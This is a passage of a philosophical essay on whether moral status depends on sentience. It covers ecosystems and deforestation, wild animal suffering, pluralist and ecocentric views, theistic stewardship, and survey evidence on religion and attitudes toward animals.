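The philosopher Joshua Shepherd doubts that consciousness should determine which beings have moral status. In *Defending Sentientism*, Veit and Browning answer three arguments from his 2023 article on the moral status of non-humans.

His first argument appeals to *illusionism*, the theory that consciousness does not have the special felt qualities it seems to have. If there are no such qualities, and only beings that have them matter, then nobody matters. Veit and Browning, who are close to illusionism themselves, reply that illusionists accept that people suffer but reject a common theory about what suffering is.

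Shepherd also suggests that we can't imagine value without consciousness only because the two always go together in our own lives. This is a fair warning, since people have often failed to imagine minds unlike their own. Veit and Browning answer that even simple machines can evaluate things, as a thermostat does when it registers that a room is too cold, and that nobody has given a good reason to think such evaluations matter if nothing feels them. Finally, Shepherd argues that knowledge and achievement may be good in themselves, even if no one is conscious of them. Veit and Browning reply that these could be goods for conscious beings only. Someone can think that knowledge is good for people without thinking that it is good for an encyclopedia, because what makes a life go well is a different question from which beings count.

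François Kammerer raised a more radical doubt in 2022. He assumes *materialism*, the view that minds are just physical processes. When we attend to a pain, it seems to be a simple quality, unlike anything physical, that we know directly. Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, this impression is mistaken, which causes two problems for sentientists. If introspection is unreliable about what pain is, we should trust it less when it seems to show that pain is bad. And if consciousness is a physical process, other animals' processes will resemble ours to varying degrees, so in some cases there will be no fact about whether an animal is conscious. Kammerer thinks that whether an animal matters can't be so arbitrary.

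The problem with introspection is most serious for Rawlette and Sinhababu, who rely on it to show that some feelings are good or bad. But people can be wrong about what a thing is and still be right about how bad it is. A farmer who believes that Zeus throws the lightning can still see that it has burned down his barn. Kammerer could reply that pain is different, because we judge it to be bad by the very quality that we get wrong when we introspect. If so, the belief that pain is bad has no special certainty among our moral beliefs, though few of us could give it up.

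Borderline cases need not worry sentientists so much. There is no exact moment at which a child becomes old enough to make her own decisions, but her age still matters, and we give her more say as she grows up. An animal on the borderline of sentience could likewise have a weaker claim on us than a dog.

Kammerer proposes that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. He thinks scientists can study wanting by looking at what a creature does and how its mind works, without first deciding what it feels. On this view, a fly that struggles to get free might matter morally even if it feels nothing. Veit and Browning would presumably compare the fly to their simple machines. Kammerer can answer that wanting comes in degrees, and that a fly wants things in a much fuller sense than a thermostat does. But then a dog wants things in a fuller sense than a fly, so its wants should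 count for more. The choice between feeling and wanting makes little difference for the piglet, because it feels the knife and wants the pain to stop.

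## What about rainforests and other ecosystems?

A sentientist can condemn clearing a rainforest because of the animals in it, many of which feel and want things. Craig thought the rainforest's own lack of feelings and wants left a serious gap in any ethics that rests on awareness of pain. But a hospital can't suffer either, and we would still condemn a man who burned one down, because of the patients.

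### What happens when people clear a forest

Brazil's part of the Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometres of forest between August 2025 and July 2026. According to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026), this was the smallest annual loss on record. Biologists have counted 1,658 birds per square kilometre of rainforest in French Guiana and 1,910 in Peru. In the Brazilian states that have lost the most forest, a square kilometre may hold between 35 and 81 monkeys. If the cleared land was typical, even this unusually good year affected millions of animals:

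| Animals | Per square kilometre | In 3,335 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,658 to 1,910 | 5.5 to 6.4 million |
| Monkeys | 35 to 81 | 117,000 to 270,000 |

These totals are rough, since loggers and fires had probably damaged some of the land already. They also leave out bats, frogs, lizards and insects. In Australia, RSPCA and Greenpeace (2024) estimate that land clearing in Queensland and New South Wales kills, injures or displaces about 100 million animals a year, the great majority of them reptiles.

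Few of the displaced animals resettle safely nearby. *The invisible harm* (Finn and Stephens, 2017) describes prolonged injuries, pain and distress as animals try to survive on the cleared land or wherever they have fled. Finn and Stephens conclude that officials who permit clearing are permitting the death of most of the animals present.

Clearing also harms people. Land without trees heats up, and *Tropical deforestation is associated with considerable heat-related mortality* (Reddington, Smith and Butt, 2025) links this local warming to about 28,000 deaths a year across the tropics. It estimates that deforestation between 2001 and 2020 exposed 345 million people to the warming. A hectare of Amazon forest holds very roughly 150 tonnes of carbon, so if all of it reached the air, the year's clearing would add about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

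The sentientist has to weigh all this against what people gain. Ranchers turn most of the cleared land into cattle pasture. Ranching provides food and wages, but most people who buy the beef could eat something else, and cattle can suffer too. The American philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks that if environmentalists and defenders of animals should agree about anything, they should agree about beef. In *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic* (1997), he argues that concern for animals can by itself do much to protect the environment.

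So a sentientist has strong reasons to protect the Amazon. What he can't say is that we owe anything *to* the forest.

### The last man

All of these reasons concern harm to someone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) described a case in which none of them was meant to apply. In his example, which *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) quotes, the last man on Earth "lays about him, eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing". We can suppose he does it painlessly. Routley was attacking the principle that people may do what they want as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man keeps to this principle, at least if painless killing doesn't count as harm, but Routley thought the man plainly does wrong, and concluded that we need a new, environmental ethic.

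Routley's man kills animals, which a sentientist can already object to, because even a painless death deprives a monkey of whatever good life it had ahead of it. To use the case against a sentientist, we have to change it. Suppose the animals have already died out, and the man spends his last week burning the only forest left. Many people still think he shouldn't burn it.

A sentientist can question how much this reaction proves. Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, reports that many of his students see nothing wrong in most such cases. He also points out that readers may still have future generations in mind even when a story rules them out. We may, for example, half-think that new animals could evolve and would need the forest. If we add that the sun will destroy the Earth the day after the man dies, burning the trees begins to look more pointless than wicked, though not to everyone.

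Altshuler adds that it seems objectionable for the last man to deface Picasso's *Guernica*. If our reaction to the forest is of the same kind, the case is no more evidence of moral standing for forests than for paintings. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who allows that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but says that this would not be a duty *to* the painting. The last man might likewise breach a duty regarding the forest without wronging the forest. Or the fault may lie in his character, as with the man who likes pulling the wings off flies.

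Lamb concludes that Routley's example, if it works, refutes the principle about harm but leaves open what should replace it. G. E. Moore had used a similar example in 1903 to support a more definite claim. He imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. But by 1912 he thought that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling, so he no longer accepted that conclusion.

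Someone who still thinks the last man wrongs the forest after considering all this should reject sentientism. He can still believe that a dog's pain gives us duties to the dog, because feeling pain can be enough to be owed something without being necessary. He doesn't need to appeal to God either. People who condemn the last man are usually thinking about the forest, though Craig could say that God would still be there to forbid the fire.

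### Leopold, Callicott and Rolston

*Ecocentrism* is the view that wholes such as ecosystems and species matter morally for their own sake. Its best-known source is *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), by the American forester Aldo Leopold. He began his argument with Odysseus, who hanged his slave girls on returning from Troy. By the standards of the time this was not improper, because they were his property. According to the essay *Environmental Ethics*, Leopold thought that ethics had first covered relations between individuals, and later relations between individuals and society, but had not yet reached the land and the animals and plants that live on it. He meant his *land ethic* to be the next step. He wrote that an action is right when it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...".

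In 1980 the philosopher J. Baird Callicott used Leopold's land ethic to attack the defenders of animals. He argued that they had more in common with people who care only about humans than with environmentalists, since both base moral standing on some feature of individuals and ignore the community those individuals belong to. He called farm animals "living artifacts". He thought some bacteria might deserve more respect than dogs because they do more for the health of nature. He said the land ethic gives more value to "inanimate entities such as oceans and lakes, mountains, forests, and wetlands" than to individual animals.

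Callicott's list includes both things that Craig accused a godless ethics of leaving out. Craig thought that people without God would have to base duties on awareness of pain. But naturalism doesn't commit anyone to sentientism, because forests and oceans are as much a part of the natural world as pains are. If sentientism covers too little, a naturalist can reject it without giving up naturalism.

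Callicott later regretted the tone of his essay, and when he reprinted it in 1989, he said it was the one he would most like to revise. By 1995 he accepted that we have duties to domestic animals and thought that the land ethic favours a vegetarian diet. He also changed his mind about value. According to Jamieson, by 1986 Callicott had adopted a theory, which he traced to Hume and Darwin, that ecosystems have value only if there is somebody to value them. This weakens his answer to Craig, who wants objective duties. Just as Hume had difficulty with a society that enjoys hurting cats, Callicott would find it hard to criticise, on its own terms, a society that had stopped caring about forests.

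Holmes Rolston kept to the older view. Rolston (1993) thought people can have duties *to* the natural world as well as duties concerning it. He held that the value in animals, plants, species and ecosystems existed before anyone noticed it, which would pass Craig's test for objectivity. Rolston was a Christian, but an atheist could hold the same view, just as Wielenberg holds that the badness of pain needs no further foundation. Few philosophers have followed Rolston, partly because of what he thought his view implied. Jamieson mentions two of these implications, that we should sometimes leave an animal to suffer when we could easily help and that we have a positive duty *not* to be vegetarian.

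### What is good for an ecosystem?

An oak has a good of its own, at least in the thin sense that Taylor described, but it is much harder to say what is good for an ecosystem. A lake may slowly fill with silt and become a marsh, then a wood. We could call this the death of the lake or the growth of the wood, and nothing about the place settles which is right. Natural selection never favoured lakes that stay lakes in the way it favoured trees with good roots.

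Lawrence Johnson thinks that ecosystems, like people, have an interest in the integrated functioning of their life processes. The organisation Animal Ethics objects in *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* that a person in an irreversible coma has no interest in going on living, even if her body works perfectly, because she will never experience anything again. This is plausible, but Johnson is unlikely to accept it, because it assumes that interests require experience. Lakes are a greater problem for him, because he has to say which life processes belong to a lake before he can say that they are going well.

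An ecocentrist could give up the idea that anything is good *for* an ecosystem and still value ecosystems for their own sake. A cathedral may be worth keeping for its own sake even though it has no welfare. But if forests matter in the same way, clearing one can destroy something precious without wronging the forest, and our duty to protect it is not owed to it.

The other main objection is that an ecocentrist may put the ecosystem above its members. Suppose deer are eating the last patch of a rare plant. If only the ecosystem matters, we should shoot the deer, however much each of them wants to live. Regan said that such a view might fairly be called "environmental fascism". The same reasoning also seems to apply to people, who do far more damage to ecosystems than deer. Almost no ecocentrist thinks we should cull people, and Animal Ethics takes this as a sign that they don't really believe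 their own theory.

That is a fair objection to an ecocentrist who thinks individuals count only as parts of the whole. But Leopold also wrote of respect for our fellow members of the community, as well as for the community itself. Someone who thinks both matter can refuse to kill people for the sake of a forest, but then has to explain why killing deer for it is permissible. That explanation requires an account of what individuals are owed, which is the question the defenders of animals started with.

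### Suffering in the wild

Sentientists have a harder problem of their own, because life in the wild is often terrible. In 1984 the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that defenders of animals would have to support giving wild animals contraceptives so that fewer would be born to suffer, turning wilderness into farms where animals could be well cared for, and adopting starving deer as pets.

The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta has argued that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, because most animals die soon after birth. One of his examples is the cod in the Gulf of Maine. He took there to be about a million adults, each laying a million eggs a year. He guessed that a tenth of the eggs hatch, put the chance that the young can feel at one in ten, and allowed ten seconds of suffering for each one that dies:

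1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 100 billion seconds.

That is more than 3,000 years of suffering for every year that passes, in one species in one gulf.

Rainforests are full of frogs and insects that produce far more young than can survive. This could reverse the case against clearing them. Clearing a forest kills the animals in it once. If the forest is left standing, huge numbers of animals will be born there every year, indefinitely, and most will soon starve or be eaten. If these lives are bad on the whole, a sentientist who simply adds up pleasures and pains may have to be glad that the forest is gone. Animal Ethics' *What's the difference between respect for sentient beings and environmentalism?* (2023) accepts that greater biodiversity can be harmful if it results in more suffering.

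Jeff McMahan has raised a similar question about predators. He argued that if people could gradually replace meat-eating species with plant-eating ones, without causing ecological disaster, they would have a moral reason to do it. Lions do no wrong by killing zebras, but people can still ask whether to prevent the killing.

Horta's sum counts suffering but leaves out pleasure. If each adult cod had a little over a day's worth more pleasure than pain each year, the total would be 100 billion seconds, enough to balance all the suffering of the young. The young may also enjoy their short lives, and their predators benefit from eating them. But ten seconds of being eaten may be much worse than a day of swimming is good, and nobody knows whether a newly hatched cod feels anything. We can't tell from such figures whether the sea contains more good than bad. A case for saving the Amazon on these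 grounds would depend on the same sort of guess about tadpoles.

Most people who think about intervening in nature agree that we would probably make things worse at present. When wolves returned to Yellowstone in 1995, they killed some elk and frightened many others away from the best grazing. The elk then ate fewer young willows and aspens, which benefited beavers and songbirds, though ecologists disagree about how much of the recovery was due to the wolves. Anyone who had kept the wolves out for the sake of the elk would have affected dozens of other species without knowing it. McMahan accepts the need for caution. The risk of making things worse is a good reason to leave predators alone for now, but it would no longer apply if we learned enough ecology.

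### Do we owe wild animals help?

The argument for policing nature needs more than the premise that only sentient beings matter. MacClellan (2012), in *Minding Nature*, identifies two further assumptions. The first is that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves. The second is that we must bring about as much good as possible, or that animals have a right to be kept safe and well. A sentientist can reject either assumption. One who rejects the first might think it valuable that free animals live their own lives, whatever happens to them. One who rejects the second might think, as Regan does in his theory of rights, that morality limits what we may do to animals without making us responsible for everything that happens to them.

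Clare Palmer developed the second idea in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), where she compared two events. In 2007 thousands of wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in Kenya, and hardly anybody thought that the people watching had failed in a duty. A few months later, inspectors in England found more than a hundred neglected horses on a farm, many of them starving or already dead, and the public was outraged. The wildebeest could suffer as much as the horses. Palmer argues that we have a duty not to harm any sentient animal, but a duty to help only those whose situation we caused. People breed horses and fence them in, so that they can't look after themselves, whereas nobody had made the wildebeest depend on human help.

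On this view, we don't have to stop lions from killing or feed cod, but we must not clear the forest, because we would be harming the animals ourselves. Palmer also thinks that people who destroy wild animals' homes may come to owe them help, as the ranchers in Brazil may to the monkeys they displaced. She can condemn the clearing without deciding whether animals such as tadpoles have, on average, lives worth living.

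Palmer's view is less convincing when help is easy. If a walker could lift a trapped fawn out of a ditch in a few seconds, it seems callous to walk past, although he did not put it there. Palmer allows him to help but doesn't require it. Most of us think he would have to help a lost child in the same ditch, even if he had no connection with her. A sentientist could answer that we have some duty to help wild animals too, as long as it takes little effort and we can be fairly sure of doing good. That duty would cover the fawn without requiring us to reorganise whole ecosystems such as the Serengeti. It wouldn't satisfy McMahan, who would ask whether we should end predation if we could one day do so easily and safely. Someone who values the freedom of wild animals would still have a reason to refuse, but it is hard to say how much pain that freedom justifies.

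### More than one kind of value

Jamieson offers sentientists a way to care about forests for their own sake. He distinguishes *primary* value, which belongs only to creatures whose lives can go better or worse from their own point of view, from *derivative* value, which depends on a thing's place in those creatures' lives. Derivative value can be very great. During the Second World War, Churchill had works of art moved out of London to protect them from bombs, although the money spent on this could have saved lives. Jamieson thinks Churchill may have been right. Paintings matter because of what they mean to people, but someone who loves a painting loves it for itself, not for the pleasant feelings it brings. Jamieson thinks we can love a river or a desert in the same way.

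Jamieson admits that we can't prove to someone that he ought to value a desert. We can take him camping and show him the night animals and the changing colours of the rocks, and he may still go home wanting only a burger and a beer. Jamieson says that such a person lacks sensitivity, while a person who doesn't care about gorillas lacks objectivity. This describes the difference well, but it makes protecting forests depend on people learning to love them. The last man never has, and Jamieson could say little against him except that he is insensitive.

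A *pluralist* goes further and holds that several different things matter in their own right. In *Moral Status* (1997), Mary Anne Warren, whose criticism of Regan came up earlier, argued that no single property determines what we owe to something. She defended separate principles for living things, sentient beings and moral agents, and another that gives ecologically important species and habitats a stronger claim on us. A pluralist can say that the monkeys, the people and the forest itself each give us a reason not to clear the Amazon, and that Craig and the sentientists were mistaken to look for a single basis for duties.

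If there is more than one principle, nobody can say exactly how to weigh one against another. A rare plant and the deer eating it both have a claim, and the pluralist has no common unit for comparing them. Sometimes a practical solution makes the comparison unnecessary. In the 1990s, scientists in South Africa's Kruger National Park tested contraceptives on elephants as an alternative to shooting them. Gary Varner, a defender of animals, even supports some hunting when its purpose is to secure the overall welfare of the hunted species or to protect its ecosystem. In other cases somebody has to choose, but people also choose between honesty and kindness without a common unit, and few conclude that only one of them is a real value.

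Some countries now give ecosystems legal rights. Ecuador's 2008 constitution recognises the rights of nature, or Pachamama, the Andean earth mother. In 2021 the country's Constitutional Court relied on these rights to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest, and held that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. In 2014 New Zealand's parliament made Te Urewera, the forest homeland of the Tūhoe people, a legal person, in an act that describes it as a place of spiritual value with its own life force. Both laws draw on religious ideas, but not on a creator's command. In 2022 Spain's parliament granted rights to the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon where fish had died in huge numbers, after more than 600,000 people signed a petition for this. It did so on ecological grounds, without appealing to religion.

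Legal rights are weak evidence about what matters for its own sake. Companies have them too, though nobody thinks we could be cruel to a company. In 2018, Colombia's Supreme Court declared the Colombian Amazon a subject of rights in a case brought by 25 children and young people, and it relied heavily on the harm that deforestation would do to them and to future generations. A sentientist could have given most of the same reasons. But the laws do show that people can think of protecting a forest for its own sake without believing in a divine command.

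Ecuador's court has also tried to fit individual animals into the same system. In 2022 it ruled on a case about Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived with a family for 18 years and died soon after officials moved her to a zoo. The judges held that wild animals have rights of their own as part of nature. They added that a predator that kills its prey does not violate those rights.

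## What does a God-given duty to look after the Earth cover?

Craig thinks a monkey and a forest both belong to God, who has put people in charge of them, so unlike Ecuador's judges, he doesn't have to work out how both could have rights. A steward is someone who manages property for its owner. If the owner of an estate goes abroad, his steward has to feed the dogs, tend the woods and keep the lake clean. His reason for doing each is that the owner told him to, so he doesn't need a theory of what dogs and lakes have in common.

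The main attraction of stewardship is that it doesn't depend on whether animals feel pain. If biologists proved that flies feel nothing, a man who pulled off their wings for fun would still be damaging something that belongs to God. Stewardship also explains why people have duties that lions lack, since God gave the job of looking after the Earth to people.

Even if the duty to look after animals comes from God, what it requires often depends on whether they feel pain, so the theist still has to find out which animals do. Sawing a branch off a tree can be part of looking after it, but a steward who saws off a dog's leg has to use an anaesthetic because the dog feels pain. Craig forbids only *needless* harm, so a fishing crew that wants to obey God has to know whether fish suffer as they suffocate before deciding whether stunning them is worth the cost. Craig recommended stunning farm animals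 because they feel pain.

### What the Bible says about animals

Craig bases the duty on "the creation mandate given by God to man". He cites no verse, but Christians usually use this phrase for Genesis 1:28, and those who believe in stewardship read it together with Genesis 2:15. Other passages deal with animals more directly, and some of them are much less gentle:

| Passage | What it says |
|---|---|
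| Genesis 1:28 | God tells people to fill the Earth, subdue it, and rule over the fish, the birds and every living thing that moves |
| Genesis 2:15 | God puts the man in the garden of Eden to work it and take care of it |
| Exodus 23:5 | Help a donkey that has collapsed under its load, even if its owner hates you |
| Deuteronomy 22:6–7 | You may take eggs or chicks from a nest, but let the mother go |
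| Deuteronomy 25:4 | Do not muzzle an ox while it is treading out the grain |
| Proverbs 12:10 | Good people know what their animals need |
| Leviticus 1 | How to kill, cut up and burn a bull, a sheep or a bird as an offering to God |
| 1 Samuel 15:3 | God orders King Saul to kill all the Amalekites, including babies, and their oxen, sheep, camels and donkeys |

The Hebrew verb for "rule" in Genesis 1:28 can describe violent rule. McLaughlin, in *Nonhuman Animals in Christian Theology*, argues that it doesn't here, because God then gives people only plants to eat. God first allows people to eat meat after Noah's flood, in a passage that says animals will fear and dread them but no longer mentions people's rule over animals. God then makes a covenant with the animals as well as with Noah's family. In the Book of Job, God sends rain on land where nobody lives, which suggests that he cares about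 places that are no use to people.

Craig needs passages like the one in Job because the mandate itself doesn't mention keeping forests standing or seas clean. He infers those duties from God's ownership of the Earth and evident care for it. This is reasonable, but other Christians draw different inferences. Christian Animal Rights Association's *Dominion* stresses that the verses about ruling animals come just before the ones about eating plants. Christian Research Institute's *Thy (Animal) Kingdom Come, Our Will Be Done* says people who read the verses this way overlook the parts of Scripture that allow, and even command, people to eat and use animals. Christians who sincerely accept a duty of stewardship could therefore disagree about whether they may run a pig farm at all.

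The Bible's harsher passages are difficult for anyone who thinks it plainly teaches kindness to animals. God drowns almost every land animal because of human wickedness, and the smell of Noah's burnt offering of animals then pleases him. McLaughlin cites the biblical scholar Cyril Rodd, who observes that nobody in the Old Testament criticises sacrifice for the sake of the animals. The prophet Samuel condemns Saul for sparing the best of the Amalekites' livestock.

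A theist can reply that an owner may do things with his property that a steward may not decide to do for himself. This fits the idea of stewardship well, but it also suggests that the Amalekites' sheep had no claim of their own to set against the order to kill them. (Whether God could have commanded cruelty in general is a separate problem.)

### Three explanations of the law about the mother bird

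In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul quotes the law about the ox and asks whether God is concerned about oxen. He answers that the law was written for our sake, and uses it to argue that preachers deserve material support.

Thomas Aquinas treated the law about the mother bird in the same way. In his *Summa contra Gentiles*, abridged in English as *Of God and His Creatures*, he argues that God provides for rational beings for their own sake and for everything else for the sake of rational beings. Only rational beings control their own acts. Other creatures are like tools, which a workman looks after because he needs them. He also compares the universe to an army, which has soldiers for their own sake and grooms and armourers for the sake of the soldiers. Grooms are an awkward example, since a groom matters even if he never helps a soldier. Aquinas concludes that people do animals no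 injustice by killing them or using them "in any other way". He says God protects the mother bird because people who are cruel to animals may go on to be cruel to one another, because the harm may cost somebody money, or because the law has some further meaning, as Paul thought.

Some of Aquinas's defenders think his principles support more than this. Catholic Answers' *Cruelty to Animals* argues that those principles can show cruelty to be sinful in itself, whatever its consequences. Barad points out that Aquinas ranks animals above plants, and objects to critics who say he regarded animals as mere things. But a higher rank doesn't by itself create a duty, since a gold cup ranks above a tin one and we owe nothing to either. I think McLaughlin is closer to the truth when he says Aquinas can support conserving animals for people's benefit, but can't support direct concern for an individual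 animal without giving up his basic claims.

The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides, whose work Aquinas knew, had explained the same law in the twelfth century by the bird's distress. In *The Guide of the Perplexed*, he says that a mother's love for her young doesn't depend on reason, so an animal can suffer as a woman would when her young are taken or killed. Elsewhere he gives a reason closer to Aquinas's, that such laws keep us from forming cruel habits. Rabbis had long recognised a general duty concerning *tsa'ar ba'alei chayim*, the suffering of living creatures. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic discussions, even allows people to set aside some rabbinic restrictions on the Sabbath to help an animal that has fallen into water.

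Muslim jurists also wrote about what people owe to animals. In the thirteenth century, Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam listed the rights of livestock against their owners. An owner must feed his animals even when they are too old or sick to be useful, must not load them with more than they can bear, and must not slaughter their young in front of them. The first rule would have protected the old dog in Kant's example. Like Craig, ibn Abd al-Salam believed that duties come from God's law, but he also held that animals have rights.

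Pope Francis tried to move Catholic teaching in this direction in *Laudato si'* (2015), his letter on the environment. He wrote that dominion does not entitle people to do as they like with other creatures, and that these creatures have a value of their own in God's eyes. He also hoped that every creature would share in eternal life, "resplendently transfigured", although Augustine and Aquinas had excluded animals from it. But when he condemned cruelty to animals, he repeated the official Catholic view that it is contrary to human dignity, which seems closer to Aquinas's view than to ibn Abd al-Salam's.

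### Who is wronged when someone beats a dog?

If the steward beats his employer's dog, the employer can complain that the steward has mistreated his property, just as he could if the steward had broken a vase. If our duties to look after animals are owed only to God, then someone who beats a dog wrongs God but not the dog.

Regan objects to the view that a man who kicks your dog wrongs only you. His objection also applies to a God-given duty to look after the Earth, with God as the owner. In an essay for The Philosopher, the legal scholar Gary Francione expects most of us to think that a man who secretly tortures animals in his basement violates an obligation he owes to the animals. Calling him a bad steward seems to leave out the main thing wrong with what he does.

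The Anglican priest Andrew Linzey, one of the best-known Christian defenders of animals, comes close to saying that only God is wronged. In *The Theos-Rights of Animals*, an extract from a 1987 book, he says that the rights he defends are "properly and solely God's rights". Wade (2004), in *Animal theology and ethical concerns*, sums up his view by saying that when people violate these rights, the Creator is "wronged in his creation". But Linzey also wants to say that the animals are wronged, on the grounds that "their Creator's own creation can be wronged". This doesn't explain how the animals themselves are wronged. If I scratch your car, I wrong you, but I don't wrong the car.

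A theist has a better answer, which is that a duty can be owed to someone other than whoever created it. When parliament passes a law that landlords must repair their tenants' roofs, a landlord who ignores it wrongs his tenants. Similarly, God could command us to treat dogs as mattering for their own sake, and a man who beat a dog would then wrong the dog as well as disobey God. Theists need an answer like this for human beings anyway. According to divine command theory, murder breaches a duty because God forbids it, but hardly any theist thinks that murder wrongs only God and not the victim.

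There are limits to what even God could command us to do for a thing's own sake. He could forbid us to chip a certain stone, but we could hardly obey him by sparing it for its own sake, because nothing is good or bad for a stone. For the same reason, Parliament can fine people for damaging lamp-posts but can't make them repair one for the lamp-post's sake. A dog can be a victim partly because things can go badly for it, most clearly when it is in pain.

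The theist can accept this and still deny that the dog's capacity for pain grounds the duty. People need to be able to choose before they can have a right to vote, but the ability to choose doesn't give them that right in a country without elections. Likewise, the dog's capacity for pain could be necessary for us to owe it anything, while God's command creates the duty. I think this position is coherent, but it means that the command to look after the Earth produces different kinds of duty. People would owe some duties to dogs as well as to God, and duties about oceans to God alone. Unless living things can have interests without feeling anything, as biocentrists believe, the theist will agree with the sentientist that, of the things on Earth, we can owe duties only to those that feel.

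### Do animals have worth because God made them?

Theists can also say that we owe something to animals because they have worth of their own as God's creatures. In Genesis, God sees that the animals are good before he makes any people, but he also sees that the dry land and the seas are good. If a dog's worth comes from being made by God, it is unclear why beating a dog is worse than beating a rock, which God also made.

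Linzey faced this problem. In a review of Linzey's 1987 book *Christianity and the Rights of Animals*, Lucas explains that Linzey had earlier based animal rights on sentience but came to think this inadequate and turned to God's rights instead. Lucas points out that this might seem to give rights to vegetables, insects and stones. Linzey answered that the Bible gives a special status to creatures of flesh and blood that God's Spirit animates, by which he meant human beings and other mammals. He noted that God made birds and fish on a different day, and he granted that they have some value, though perhaps less.

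Yet in one of the book's strongest passages, reproduced in *Quotations Rev. Andrew Linzey*, Linzey says that keeping a de-beaked hen in a battery cage violates God's right because it perverts the natural life God gave her. He prefers this argument to "speculating how far" such animals suffer. It would be useful if we couldn't tell whether hens feel pain. But a gardener who trains a pear tree flat against a wall also forces it out of its natural shape. Nobody thinks this is comparable to battery farming, and the obvious difference is that the hen can suffer.

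Linzey could answer that God's choice to make a covenant with animals, rather than anything they can feel, sets them apart. But the covenant in Genesis 9 explicitly includes birds, so it doesn't support putting mammals above hens. And if God chose animals without regard to what they are like, his choice wouldn't explain why causing them pain is a particularly bad way to treat them.

Adams's theory of goodness suggests that resemblance to God is another source of worth. A dog presumably resembles God more than a rock does because it is aware of things, wants things and can show affection. On this view, the dog's own capacities give it worth, and God is the standard that makes those capacities valuable. Both can be true, just as a plank is two metres long because of its own size even though a metal bar in Paris once set the standard for the metre.

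This answer explains much better than Linzey's why dogs matter more than rocks, but it fits poorly with the contrast Craig drew in 2016. He said that someone without God "must find something in animals themselves to warrant their ethical treatment", which suggests that a theist doesn't have to. But a theist who appeals to animals' resemblance to God finds much the same thing in them as Singer does. The theist and Singer then disagree about whether a dog's awareness could matter if there were no God for the dog to resemble.

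### Do believers treat animals better?

Craig also claimed that theists are "much better placed" than atheists to promote the ethical treatment of animals. If he meant only that theists can better justify duties to animals, no survey can test his claim, because how people behave doesn't show what grounds their duties. But "promote" suggests that belief in God should also help change how people treat animals, and psychologists have collected some evidence about that.

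A large survey counts against Craig. Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, analysed how strongly 44,833 people in 45 European countries agreed in 2008 with the statement "Humans were meant to rule over nature". Religious people agreed more strongly, even after he allowed for age, sex, education, income and politics. The difference was small. His estimate implies that if half of a group of non-religious people agreed, about 55% of otherwise similar religious people would. Agreeing also doesn't show that someone is unkind to animals, since Craig could agree and add that people were meant to rule as stewards.

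Jaeger's Dutch data are more informative, because they concern chickens and pigs. In 2012, about 1,560 people rated eating meat from conventional farms on a scale from −3 to 3. Members of a religion or church rated it 0.42 points more favourably than otherwise similar people, and were about five percentage points more likely to call it morally acceptable. But the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they ate meat, or in whether they felt guilt or shame when they thought about it.

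A study of American undergraduates found the opposite. Lifshin, Greenberg and Sullivan (2018), in *Religiosity and Support for Killing Animals*, asked students whether they supported killing animals for purposes such as experiments or controlling overpopulation. Those who believed in God supported it less than those who didn't. But support was lowest among the moderately religious, and higher among the very religious and the non-religious. Dolan (2018), in *Those high and low in religiosity*, reports that the sample was 1,078 students, most of them Christian, and that Lifshin warned that something other than religion might explain the pattern.

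More recent work again finds greater concern for animals among non-religious people. *Egalitarian and Continuity-Based Views Mediate the Link Between Nonreligiosity and Concern* (Rabinovitch and Parzuchowski, 2025) reports three studies of people from Jewish and Christian backgrounds. In the first, with 253 participants, religious and non-religious people each saw their own group as more typical of people who help animals. In the second, with 133 participants, atheists and agnostics gave more support to protecting migrating amphibians. In the third, with 461 participants, people with atheistic beliefs were more willing to support and pay for the rescue of animals from a flood, apparently because they saw animals as more like themselves.

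*Atheists and Agnostics Largest ‘Religious’ Demographic in Animal Rights* reports that 55% of the nearly 300 American vegans Wrenn surveyed in 2017 were atheists and another 18% were agnostics. Both proportions are far higher than in the American population. The survey shows that many people who make sacrifices for animals do so without believing in God. It doesn't show that atheists in general do much for animals, since hardly any atheists are vegans.

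The type of religion may matter more than whether someone is religious. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research on farm animals, cites a survey of five Christian denominations in which the more liberal ones generally had more humane attitudes. *Attitudes of Young Adults toward Animals* found no overall difference in attitude between Belgian and Dutch school pupils who said religion was important in their lives and the rest of the 257 pupils studied. Comparing believers with unbelievers mixes people who think God wants them to protect animals with people who think God made animals for their use.

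### Does preaching stewardship help?

Pasaribu, Takwin and Martens (2022), in *The role of religious narratives and religious orientation*, tested the effect of stewardship more directly, with teachers and school staff in East Java, a mainly Muslim province of Indonesia. One group read religious texts about safeguarding nature, another read texts about humans as the noblest of God's creatures, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated how acceptable it was to harm animals in various ways, on a scale from one to five. The stewardship group averaged 0.20 points lower than the group that read about human nobility and 0.14 points lower than the group that read nothing. Individual scores typically varied by about half a point, so these effects are modest.

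They may also be too large. To check that people had read their text, the researchers asked them to choose between pairs of statements, such as one saying that humans are superior to other beings and one saying that environmental damage is worrying. They then dropped 272 people whose choices didn't fit the text they had been given, including nearly half of the stewardship group. But someone could read a text about safeguarding nature carefully and still prefer the statement about human superiority, so the researchers probably removed many people whom the text had failed to persuade. They dropped nobody in this way from the group that read nothing, so the comparison with that group is especially doubtful.

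Shin and Preston found a similar effect on concern about climate change. In their *Green as the gospel*, which covers three studies and 1,389 people, religious participants who read Bible passages supporting stewardship became more concerned than those who read passages about dominion or an unrelated text. This experiment had 588 participants, according to the Illinois News Bureau. It did not cover animals, but it gives some support to the idea that believers respond to stewardship when they read about it in their own scriptures.

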